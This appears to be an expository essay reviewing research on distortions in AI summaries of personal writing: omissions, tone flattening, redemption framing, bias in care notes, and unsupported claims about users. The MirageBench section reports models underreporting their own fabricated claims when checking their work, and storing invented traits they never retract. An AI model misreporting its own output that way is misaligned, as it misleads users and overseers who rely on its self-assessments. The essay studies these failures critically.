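Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can search the source for an invented claim and find no match, but an omission leaves no words in the summary to check. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models found deletions much less reliably than insertions, even with both versions of a document side by side. People seem to detect the two more evenly. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did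 about equally well on omissions and false statements.

#### Listing the facts first

The judges were better at finding omissions when the researchers had them check for one fact at a time. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step rates each fact's importance. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. If a critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and names the fact.

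This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A cheaper method used a single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them, with room to reason. It caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission, still missing nearly two-thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result in the paired comparison rose from 57 to 63 percent. With a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 79 percent.

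The benchmark may favor this approach because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts. They answer that a cruder recipe with different prompts did about as well in the paired comparison. They also showed a physician, who was one of the authors, ten notes on which the list method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which method had given which verdict. The physician sided with the list method all ten times. The researchers had to reset the single-prompt method's threshold before it was usable on real notes from commercial scribes.

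Their results also count against using average coverage to detect omissions. Complete notes averaged 95.3 percent coverage and notes with a missing fact averaged 92.9 percent, a small gap because one fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At the same false alarm rate, a cutoff on average coverage caught 7.6 percent of the notes with a missing fact, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent using the same verdicts. For a fifty-page journal, a coverage figure would be almost no help in telling whether the summary had dropped the sentence that mattered most to the writer.

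The rule depends on knowing which facts are critical. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement was 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.662, but the models and most of the details were different, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement. In medicine, a rubric can draw on what clinicians agree is dangerous to omit, such as an allergy. There is no comparable agreement about diaries, and a general rubric could easily rank the word "mostly" as trivial.

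Both methods did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the rule about critical facts caught none. For example, a summary of the diary might skip Thursday but mention "the job Dan got instead of you" in its last line. This kind of omission is less serious because an attentive reader can recover the fact.

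### Summaries of counseling sessions

*Mitigating Semantic Drift* (Kumar, Rajawat and Ntoutsi, 2025) studied summaries of motivational interviewing, using a public collection of 131 demonstration sessions, some of them deliberately bad. Experts rated each session from 1 to 5 on six qualities: drawing out the client's motives, collaboration, respect for the client's autonomy, direction, empathy, and a nonjudgmental attitude.

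Older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek then summarized 34 of the sessions. Experts rated the summaries on the same six scales, and the models rated them too, including their own. Kumar and colleagues call the gap between a summary's ratings and the experts' ratings semantic drift. The experts agreed moderately with each other on the 15 sessions used to measure agreement (a kappa of about 0.5), so a one-point drift on a single summary could easily be a difference between raters.

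Empathy ratings can reveal distortions that checking claims can miss. A summary could report every statement correctly while making a cold session sound warm. But the ratings are a poor guide to whether the summary got the facts right or left any out.

For example, in one of the printed sessions, a patient who wants antibiotics for a sore throat tells the doctor that they have waited half an hour, can barely swallow, are worried about infecting their children, and could lose their job. The doctor apologizes for running late, diagnoses a virus and recommends paracetamol. The patient walks out after the doctor calls the worry about the job "a little bit of grand staging".

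ChatGPT's summary correctly describes the doctor as dismissive and quotes the "grand staging" remark. It leaves out the half-hour wait, the children and the request for antibiotics. It also describes the patient as "stressed about being late". The patient does say "I'm now late", but because the summary omits the wait, a reader would probably assume the patient had arrived late. These problems need not affect the empathy rating, which should be low either way.

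The summary is organized by the six scales, which describe how the doctor behaved. This may be why it leaves out so much of what the patient came to say. It suits a supervisor assessing the doctor, but a patient who wanted a record of their own appointment would need a different summary.

### Care records in Britain

Social workers in Britain have used AI transcription tools widely and for long enough to report what happens when a summary of someone's words becomes an official record. The tools record a conversation, such as one during a home visit, transcribe it and can then draft the case note. In 2025, 85 local authorities were using the same tool.

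The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, on February 12, 2026. One of the study's questions, listed on its project page, *Transcribing trust*, was how local authorities judge whether the tools are a success. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that advises on social care law, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

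Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Some social workers told the researchers that they spent half as much time producing documents, while others saved only a few minutes. Some could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present with children and families because they weren't typing on a laptop.

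Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* also reports that some social workers felt the tools recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten. One said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it."

In the most serious error, an extrinsic one, a tool's summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the claim before the note went into the official record. If the claim had stayed, later readers would have had no reason to doubt it, since they would expect to find such information in a case note.

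Other tools put the wrong names into records. Some notes mentioned the weather or a pet when the social worker needed them to focus on the parents' intense arguments at home, which were distressing the child. Several social workers found the writing too formal, and one called the way a tool referred to children "horrific".

Local authorities rely on social workers to catch these errors, but there is little agreement on how thoroughly they should check. Bruff reported that some spent two minutes reading the draft, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway and spoke at the same webinar, said that his staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it.

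Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about a needs assessment. They rated the process much worse on nearly every measure when the description didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary.

#### Why there is no error rate

These interviews can't show how often the tools make mistakes. Measuring an error rate requires checking a known number of notes against their recordings, but the interviews provide only 39 people's recollections. The interviewees had all used the tools or helped to buy or evaluate them, and they could only describe errors that somebody had noticed. None reported uncaught errors in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records, and some of those colleagues would presumably also have reported none in their own.

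Nearly all the examples are also of things the tools added. Omissions may be rare in care records, but a missing sentence is hard to notice when the rest of the note reads well, and most of the errors found in the medical audits were omissions. A social worker who reads through a draft without going back to the recording is doing roughly what the judges did in Fox and colleagues' experiment, except that the judges had a transcript and the social worker relies on memory.

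Bruff said that local authorities' evaluations mostly focused on time saved, though they could also have measured the errors. One social worker told the researchers that their team discussed the time the tool saved but not the quality of its notes. Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, adds in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?* that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare in accuracy or bias. Parker also allows that a carefully used tool may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. Nobody can tell whether it does without comparing both kinds of notes against recordings.

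In September 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents" in family cases. The government still wants more care services to use AI, and *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) announced guidance in November to help them do so.

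Courts and care managers read these notes, and adults who were in care as children can also ask to see their files. Morgan called such a file "a record of their life", and he believes the tools have made these records more detailed. The extra detail could help someone trying to understand why they were taken from home at four, but that person would not remember the conversation and so could not check the notes against it.

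## Changes of tone, emphasis and theme in life stories

A summary can change the meaning of its source even if every claim in it is true. It can give a minor event more space than a major one, describe something painful in mild words, or link the events into a different story from the one the person told.

An American woman told an interviewer how she started work. Her parents had struggled for money and both her brothers were seriously ill, so she chose office work for the pay. The training for her first job overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take the job. This troubled her until she decided to go in "baby steps" and accepted a job at another company. A language model reduced all of this to a sentence in which "she worked in various administrative roles" and became a top performer. It then listed "Determination" and "Resilience" among her themes. The sentence may well be true, but it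 turns a frightened start into a smooth rise and leaves out most of the hardships that "Resilience" might refer to.

### Life stories summarized by small models

The example comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of this problem. Its team of computer scientists and psychologists included Dan McAdams, who developed the idea of narrative identity.

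The researchers used interviews from a long-running study of how American adults tell the story of their lives. The interviewer asked each person to imagine their life as a book and describe its main chapters. The researchers' software found this part in 154 of the 163 interviews. Interviewees spoke about 3,000 words on average in this part. Fifty-seven percent of the participants were white, 43 percent were Black, and nearly two-thirds were women.

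The interviews are private, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and the researchers could only use models that ran on their own secure machines. They chose three small ones: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model summarized each interview five times, because a model's output varies between runs. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt giving the interviewee's race and gender, and repeated the process.

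To measure changes of tone, they scored the interviews and the summaries with the same tools. One is a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work and leisure, and counts how often each category appears. Others score how positive or forceful the words are, or how close they come to the ideas of warmth and competence. The shift for one interview is then

shift = 2(m − f) / (|m| + |f|)

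where m is the average score of the model's summaries and f is the score of the source. The researchers averaged these shifts over everyone in a group, such as Black women.

If 2 percent of the words in an interview are about family and the five summaries average 3 percent, the shift is 2(3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. A fall from 3 percent to 2 percent would give −0.4. Zero means no change, and the shift ranges from −2 to 2. If a category of words is absent from the interview but appears even once in the summaries, the shift is 2, so a single word can give a rare category the maximum value.

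Short summaries drop the filler in spoken stories, such as "and so then we", so nearly every kind of meaningful word becomes more frequent. Most of the scores did rise, and Subbiah and colleagues suggest this density as the reason. A shift of 0.4 therefore does not show that a model exaggerated the importance of family. The differences between groups are more informative, but they also depend on word counts, which include the "happy" in "I was never happy there".

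### Missing deaths and plentiful resilience

The three most common themes in the summaries were "resilience", "family" and "personal growth". Subbiah and colleagues connect this with language models' known tendency to give the stories they write positive endings.

Three psychology students, one of them a doctoral student, also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. In their written comments, they repeatedly complained that the models left out or glossed over the most serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted the death of the person's brother. Another summary mentioned the murder of someone's father matter-of-factly. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, but her summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training may have taught the model to avoid the subject.

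A summary can also leave out how one part of a life led to another. One man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction, which he connected with his family, but a model wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a model turned this into "hatred for white people". Checking individual claims should catch this intrinsic error, but it would not flag the father's murder, because the summary did report it.

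The raters scored accuracy from 1 to 4, where 2 meant the summary misrepresented details and 3 meant it was mostly accurate but unclear in places. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Black interviewees | White interviewees | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.71 |
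| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 | 2.71 |

All three models summarized women's stories more accurately than men's. The larger Llama did better with white interviewees, the smaller Llama did better with Black interviewees, and Qwen did equally well with both.

The raters also found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men (25 to 33 percent, depending on the model) than of women (8 to 12 percent). They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees (8 to 21 percent).

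The word-based measures cover all 154 people. White men's stories became more positive than other groups' stories, and their summaries showed the largest relative gains in competence. Summaries of Black men gained more in warmth with all three models. But human raters scored Black interviewees' summaries from both Llama models lower for warm tone. This makes it harder to say what the word scores measure, though the two results don't strictly conflict, because a summary can describe a warm person in a cold tone.

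The clearest result came from adding a sentence about the interviewee's race and gender to the prompt. The interviews stayed the same, so the added sentence must have caused the changes in the models' answers. When it identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to name growth or self-awareness among his values. The larger Llama named "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women.

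### A prompt that invites uplift

The model had to answer the question "How does this person find meaning in life?" in five to seven sentences and then list the person's core values. This could explain much of the uplift. A brother's death may be the worst thing that ever happened to someone and still not be part of how they find meaning. A list of values is also likely to leave out grief, because values are positive almost by definition. A model told only to summarize the interview might have chosen different material. The prompt therefore makes the study a poor test of summarizing in general, but it may be a fair test of journaling apps, which often use similar prompts, such as a request for the week's "wins".

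The study also doesn't show how often the models left out a death or an assault. The researchers asked the raters about omissions, but the raters thought the summaries covered the whole interview, when the models had received only the part about life chapters, so the researchers dropped those questions and removed the affected comments. The complaint about weighty events was still common in the remaining comments, but they can't establish how many summaries had the problem.

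The sample of eight interviews is also very small. Each group's column in the table covers only four people, so one man with an unusually tangled story could lower the men's average by himself. The raters agreed only moderately, giving the same rating 58 percent of the time.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that larger models may not fix these problems and could even have subtler biases, since the smallest model produced the fewest stereotypes. Their evidence is weak. All three models are very small by current standards, and the largest was also the most accurate. The two Llama models' rates of gender stereotypes were 0.21 and 0.17, a difference that one of three raters could produce by changing their mind about one interview. Subbiah and colleagues also call many of the shifts they measured small and acknowledge that some of the models may be good enough to use.

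### The same notes about a man and a woman

Summaries of men's and women's lives may differ because the lives themselves differ. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) ruled out this explanation by comparing summaries of notes that differed only in gender. The study used notes on 617 older people receiving care in London. A model made a copy of each note with the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

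Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, but Google's Gemma, from the same year, used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 percent more about mental health. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men.

In one pair of summaries, a man went to the hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while a woman with an identical record had a "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications". Nothing in her version is false, and Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries, so the differences came almost entirely from omission and vaguer wording.

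This matters because social workers decide how much care someone gets partly from such notes. According to *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), LSE's announcement of the study, it is unclear which models English councils use. The gap between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests the choice of model matters a great deal. Both models date from 2024 and were fairly small, and the notes were at most 500 words, so the figures may not hold for newer models or longer records.

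Rickman could see the difference only by comparing the two versions. Someone who reads an AI's summary of their own year has only one, so a phrase like "a challenging period for your health" looks reasonable until they imagine what else the AI could have written.

### How often summaries change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from its source's in 21.86 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. No model turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in more than about 4 percent of its summaries of either the interviews or the reviews.

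Some of the changes may not be mistakes. In one review, the writer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and ends by returning it. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary conveys that the reviewer gave up on the tablet, which is the main thing a shopper would want to know. A summary that kept the praise and complaints in proportion would have matched the review's average tone but missed its main point.

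Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, found a more consistent flattening after preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people rate highly. The emotional tone of two models' summaries varied 30 to 40 percent less than before the training. Human raters who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the ones written after training more neutral. If larger models behave the same way, their summaries of a furious entry and a contented one would sound more alike than the entries themselves.

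Their explanation for the flattening is less convincing. They mainly blame a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version during training. But the earlier version wrote more emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should have preserved the emotion. In their results, summaries became less emotional as the penalty increased. The flattening may still be real but have a different cause.

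Studies of editing and rewriting do not show that models consistently make texts more cheerful or more muted. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models roughly doubled both the positive and the negative language in students' essays when editing them. *CLEAR* (2025) found that a Llama model made arguments more neutral in tone overall when rewriting them, although nearly half of the individual texts became more negative and just over a quarter became more positive.

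The measurements of sentiment are also unreliable. Rickman used two standard scoring tools, and their scores barely correlated (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One tool rated longer summaries more positive, while the other rated them more negative.

A single score also can't capture how the tone of a story rises and falls. If a model describes a death more mildly than the source did and changes nothing else, the summary becomes less negative. If it also drops a joke from the funeral, the average tone may match the source's, even though the summary has softened the worst moment and left out the best one.

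### Looking back too soon

The best evidence about larger models comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories from online forums, oral histories and written recollections. The rewrites had about 14 percent more emotion words than the originals and fewer uses of "I" and "my".

They also made the narrator seem to have already made sense of what happened. Phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common, as did abstract nouns like "situation" and "realization". Descriptions of what the person did or saw became less common, as did words like "because". These effects were small to medium, mostly around half a standard deviation.

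One of the original stories is about messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy online. The writer ends by describing the "purest form of happiness" at having made someone's day better. The prompt told Claude to preserve the author's voice, but Claude's version ends with an added lesson about how "a small, unplanned moment of kindness" was exactly what another person needed.

This is a serious change in a diary. Someone writing about a job they just lost doesn't yet know how things will turn out, and a summary in the tone of hindsight makes the outcome sound settled. Van Nuenen studied rewriting, so the rates may differ for summaries, but in that study three of the leading models of early 2026 all changed personal stories in the same direction.

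### Frames in short summaries

Sentiment is only one part of how a summary presents events. In an example from *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a person summarized a news article by reporting that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country had "been hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries are compatible with the facts, but the word "scandal" encourages readers to disapprove. It also takes up room in a one-sentence summary, and the model's version leaves out the donkey meat.

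Pastorino and Moosavi used three language models to label 15,499 news summaries from 27 systems as framed or not, and adjusted the results to match an expert's judgments on a sample of 320. Several of the more capable models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, framed the news more often than human writers did. The human writers also framed about 53 percent of their summaries of political news and 31 percent of those about health and science.

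The effect of model size is unclear here too. The more capable systems framed more than the weak ones, perhaps because a garbled summary has no frame to detect. But within a model family, larger models tended to frame slightly less.

An AI news summary can be compared with a human-written one, but a life story has no obvious neutral version because the person's own account already frames events in one or more ways. The relevant comparison is between the person's framing and the model's.

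### Redemption stories

"Resilience" and "personal growth" belong to a way of telling life stories that is much older than language models. McAdams calls it redemption, in which something bad happens and something good comes of it. In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self* (2022), he recalls finding this pattern in the life stories of middle-aged Americans, such as award-winning teachers and community volunteers, who did a lot for younger people. In the fullest version, the storyteller has some early advantage, notices that others suffer, forms firm values, turns setbacks into growth, and plans to go on helping people.

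Around 2000, McAdams presented these results in the Netherlands, and a woman in the audience told him the stories sounded "so American". He resisted at first but decided on the flight home that she was probably right. He then traced the pattern through American autobiographies, sermons, Hollywood films and self-help books. He now regards it as a master narrative, a template that members of a culture can use to make sense of their lives.

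Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw (2025), in *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults*, list six versions of the template:

- from sin to salvation
- from rags to riches
- from ignorance to knowledge
- from immaturity to maturity
- from bondage to freedom
- from sickness to health

They give becoming resilient as a typical example of the good outcome. They also describe research in which people who told more redemptive stories reported greater satisfaction with life and less depression. American listeners preferred these stories to others, and also preferred the people who told them. The people who rate models' answers may share this preference and so train the models to add redemption to people's stories, but none of these studies tested that.

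The template also has drawbacks. McAdams writes that it can "squeeze out rivals" that would suit some people better, especially those whose lives don't follow the expected course. He gives the example of George W. Bush, who told his life story as a recovery from drinking and aimlessness. McAdams thinks this story helped Bush become president and later made it hard for him to doubt that the Iraq war would also end well.

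Even Americans use the redemption template for fewer than half of their important memories, and this is true of difficult memories too, according to Mansfield and colleagues. Some people simply accept that an experience was hard. In one British study, participants who imagined living through a national tragedy were as likely to describe recuperation as redemption. In recuperation, someone carries on with lasting emotional scars and doesn't claim to have grown. But when Mansfield and colleagues compared the real memories of American and British students, redemption was about equally common in both groups. Their British sample had only 25 students, about a quarter of whom were citizens of other countries, so the result is weak evidence about British storytelling.

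This makes the themes in Subbiah and colleagues' study harder to interpret. Some of the resilience was surely in the interviews, since McAdams's life-story method developed alongside this research and the participants were Americans in midlife. Black participants may have told the most redemptive stories. McAdams reports in the Association for Psychological Science article *Societally-Engaged Adults See Their Lives as Redemption Stories* that Black participants in an earlier study did, which surprised him. If the same is true of these interviews, the models shifted in the wrong direction when they found less growth in the lives of men described to them as Black.

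But adding "resilience" more often would not make the summaries faithful. Nelson (2007), reviewing McAdams's book on redemption, points out that many of the Black interviewees' stories also contained lingering pain from harsh early experiences. A person can have grown through something and still be hurt by it, and a one-word theme like "resilience" leaves out the hurt.

Software for personal writing also tends to push toward the positive. *The House with a Million Windows* (2026), a paper on using interactive fiction to retell one's past, observes that earlier AI tools of this kind all aim to rework experiences toward positive themes and conclusions. Literary fiction, by contrast, often dwells on what is unresolved, which may be less comforting but is closer to many diary entries.

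### Therapy words

Therapy vocabulary can also frame a story, because many of its words imply a theory about what happened. If a writer says that a song reminded her of her ex-husband and a model writes that it "triggered" her, the new word implies that the song set off an old injury. Saying that she is "processing" the divorce implies that her feelings are part of a task she will eventually finish. These words often introduce the sickness-to-health form of the redemption plot, in which someone is wounded, works through it and starts to heal.

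In the reflection on the week's diary, calling the missed visit a "boundary" implies that the mother was asking too much and that the writer stood up to her, because setting a boundary means deciding what you will accept from someone and making that clear to them. "Healthy" adds that this was the right thing to do. But the writer had agreed to come, and then blamed the car. An excuse is almost the opposite of a boundary, since its purpose is to avoid telling the other person what you will accept.

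A model changes the meaning when it adds a phrase like "set a boundary" to the account of someone who chose plainer words. If the diarist had written "finally set a boundary with Mum", a good summary would keep the phrase, because replacing it with "you didn't visit your mother" would remove the diarist's own interpretation of the event.

### "Resilience" in the week's diary

The reflection on the diary says that getting back to running "shows your resilience". The compliment implies a recovery from a setback, but the entry doesn't show that the run was one. The writer hadn't run 5k since spring and doesn't explain why. The run would be a recovery if an injury had stopped them, but not if the reason was hot weather or boredom. The obvious setback that week is losing the job to Dan, but nothing in the entry connects the job with the run.

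The connection feels natural because of the order of events. Mansfield and colleagues compare a story's beginning with its ending and count it as redemptive if it moves from bad to good. The diary fits if it begins with the lost job and ends with the run, but the run comes last only because the summary stops on Sunday. If the app's weeks went from Sunday to Saturday, the run would open the following week's summary, and this one would end with the missed visit and the noise in the car.

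## Claims about the person that the text does not support

The Sunday run in the week's diary gives some basis for "resilience," but nothing in the diary supports the reflection's last sentence, "Underneath, you seem afraid of not being good enough."

The request is a large part of why models make unsupported claims about a person. "What do you notice about me?" implies that there is something to notice, and eight sentences about a week may not contain an answer. A friend could draw on years of acquaintance, or admit that nothing stood out. A language model has learned from a lot of writing about people who miss visits and lose jobs to someone they know, so it can nearly always produce a statement that is often true of such people. The statement is worded as an observation about one person, but it is based on the general pattern.

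Over-inference means asserting facts about a person that the evidence they gave does not support. A counselor's tentative guess may be based on just as little evidence, but the client has a chance to respond to it.

### Three facts and six requests

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured over-inference with MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as job, hobbies and living situation. The models saw only three facts about each person, written in the first person. For example, a software engineer called Alex mentioned working at a startup in Seattle, going rock climbing at the weekend, and having a cat that knocked over the coffee that morning.

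Twelve models each carried out six tasks for every person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their home. The instructions told the models to be "specific and personalized". Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then acted as the judge. It split the answers into 143,616 claims and sorted them into four classes:

- A grounded claim restates what the person said, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing.
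- A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. Someone who wrote at 4 a.m. that they had been watching anime all night might be a night owl.
- A stereotype relies on what is typical of a group, such as the claim that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design.
- A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts. One answer said that the user wanted to meet someone who shared their "passion for adventure", when they had only mentioned climbing and a cat.

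The last two classes count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

A correct guess still counts as an unsupported claim. Alex's full profile includes cooking Italian food, but a model that guessed this from the three facts would still be making it up. This is the right standard for a reflection on a diary, because the model has no full profile to check its guesses against.

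A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The annotator and the judge chose the same class for 89.8 percent of them, and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference for 95 percent. Because only one person labeled the claims, the study doesn't measure how often human annotators would disagree.

On average, the models over-inferred in 41.6 percent of their claims. The rate ranged from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the person had said. Fabricated claims were three times as common as stereotypes.

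The task made a bigger difference than the model. The table gives the percentage of claims in each class, combining all twelve models.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
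| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

(The top of this range is 59 percent in the paper's abstract.) The question about stress is closest to what people ask of a journal, and about four in ten claims in its answers were over-inference. In Alex's case, the only sign of trouble was the spilled coffee.

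Sun and colleagues suggest three causes of unsupported claims. Long answers need more claims than three facts can supply, models fill the gaps with what is typical, and some genres require details that the model has to invent. A letter of recommendation, for example, has to praise specific achievements, such as mentoring junior colleagues, and a few casual facts about hobbies and pets can't support that praise. A weekly "insight" may create similar pressure, since a reader who asks for one expects to learn something.

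The same models were far more accurate when asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and to explain each inference. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the claims in these lists incorrect. Claims that just repeat the facts lower these percentages somewhat, but the gap is so large that the request itself probably accounts for much of the invention.

The rate of unsupported claims was 37.0 percent for people who defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds, and 44.8 percent for people who fit them. All twelve models showed this gap. Perhaps unusual facts give models more to write about. If so, they would guess more about a diarist whose week looks ordinary.

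### When models check their own claims

One possible remedy is to ask the model which claims it made up. Sun and colleagues had each model sort the claims in its own answers into the same four classes and compared the results with the judge's.

Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13.0 percent, although the judge found that it had the most. Kimi K2.5 reported the most, 58.2 percent, but the judge put its rate at 43.1 percent, close to the average. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge.

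This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or absent. Twelve models is a small sample, and several come from the same companies and presumably behave similarly. The likely explanation is that models differ in how strictly they label claims. A lenient model labels almost any guess "reasonable", which lowers its reported rate without making its answers more faithful. Even if the true correlation is zero, a low self-reported rate is no reason to prefer a model.

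Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. The test was whether a model reported more over-inference in the answers that the judge rated worse than usual for that model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83. Someone using a single assistant can therefore learn something by asking which of its reflections is least reliable, though the lowest-scoring models do little better than guessing.

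### How guesses build up in memory

A guess in a single answer disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues gave the models eight more messages from a user and had them update a stored profile after each one.

GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4 nano's barely grew, from 14.5 to 15. Growth was nearly linear for nine of the twelve models. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed 5 percent or less of them from one message to the next.

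The pilot used only two invented people. Its prompt instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some of the growth came from following the prompt. The totals also include reasonable inferences, so they don't show how many of GPT-5.5's 125 attributes were unsupported.

The prompt is a weaker explanation for the failure to correct entries. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" early on and kept that entry after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The later message should at least have cast doubt on the entry, though whether it contradicts it is debatable, since the person might have been to cities for work.

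Stored guesses are a particular risk for journals because later reflections can treat them as evidence. Suppose an app stores "afraid of not being good enough" in March. In June, the writer mentions a hard week at work, and the app replies that the old fear has come back. The writer now sees a pattern that has lasted three months, although the first instance was invented and the second depends on it. (Keeping guesses apart from facts in memory is a matter of method, which has its own section.)

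### Why a year of diaries is different

These rates can't be applied directly to a journaling app. The researchers gave the models only three facts to encourage guessing, while a year of journal entries may contain thousands. If someone complains about the same manager every week, the entries support an answer to "what stresses me most?"

Some of the tasks also force a model to invent details. A job, a hobby and a cat aren't enough information to describe someone's apartment, and the prompt asked what the model *thought* the home looked like, so a user would expect a guess. The scoring was strict too. The judge could count a claim as over-inference even if the user's request implied it. For example, if someone asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they were planning a trip could count.

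For these reasons, the rate for a long diary is probably lower. But more text mostly adds evidence about what happened, not the reasons for it. A writer can record every visit they missed in a year without explaining why. A longer diary also contains more coincidences. In 365 entries, it's easy to find three bad Sundays that each happened to follow a phone call from the writer's mother.

### Why invented insights feel accurate

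People often accept unsupported claims about themselves. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in Forer's introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each a typed sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and only five students gave less than 4. They also marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and 35 accepted that they were disciplined on the outside but "worrisome and insecure inside". But only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

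One student accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements, and a thumbs-up button under an AI's reflection collects an overall rating.

The tendency to accept general descriptions as personal ones became known as the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the experiments that followed. In most of them, people rated a profile as more accurate if the experimenter said it was written specifically for them. They also preferred favorable profiles to unfavorable ones. A reflection on a diary is written specifically for the diarist, so it has the first advantage. It can also mention real details, such as Dan and the run, which make a general claim beside them look as if it came from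 the entry.

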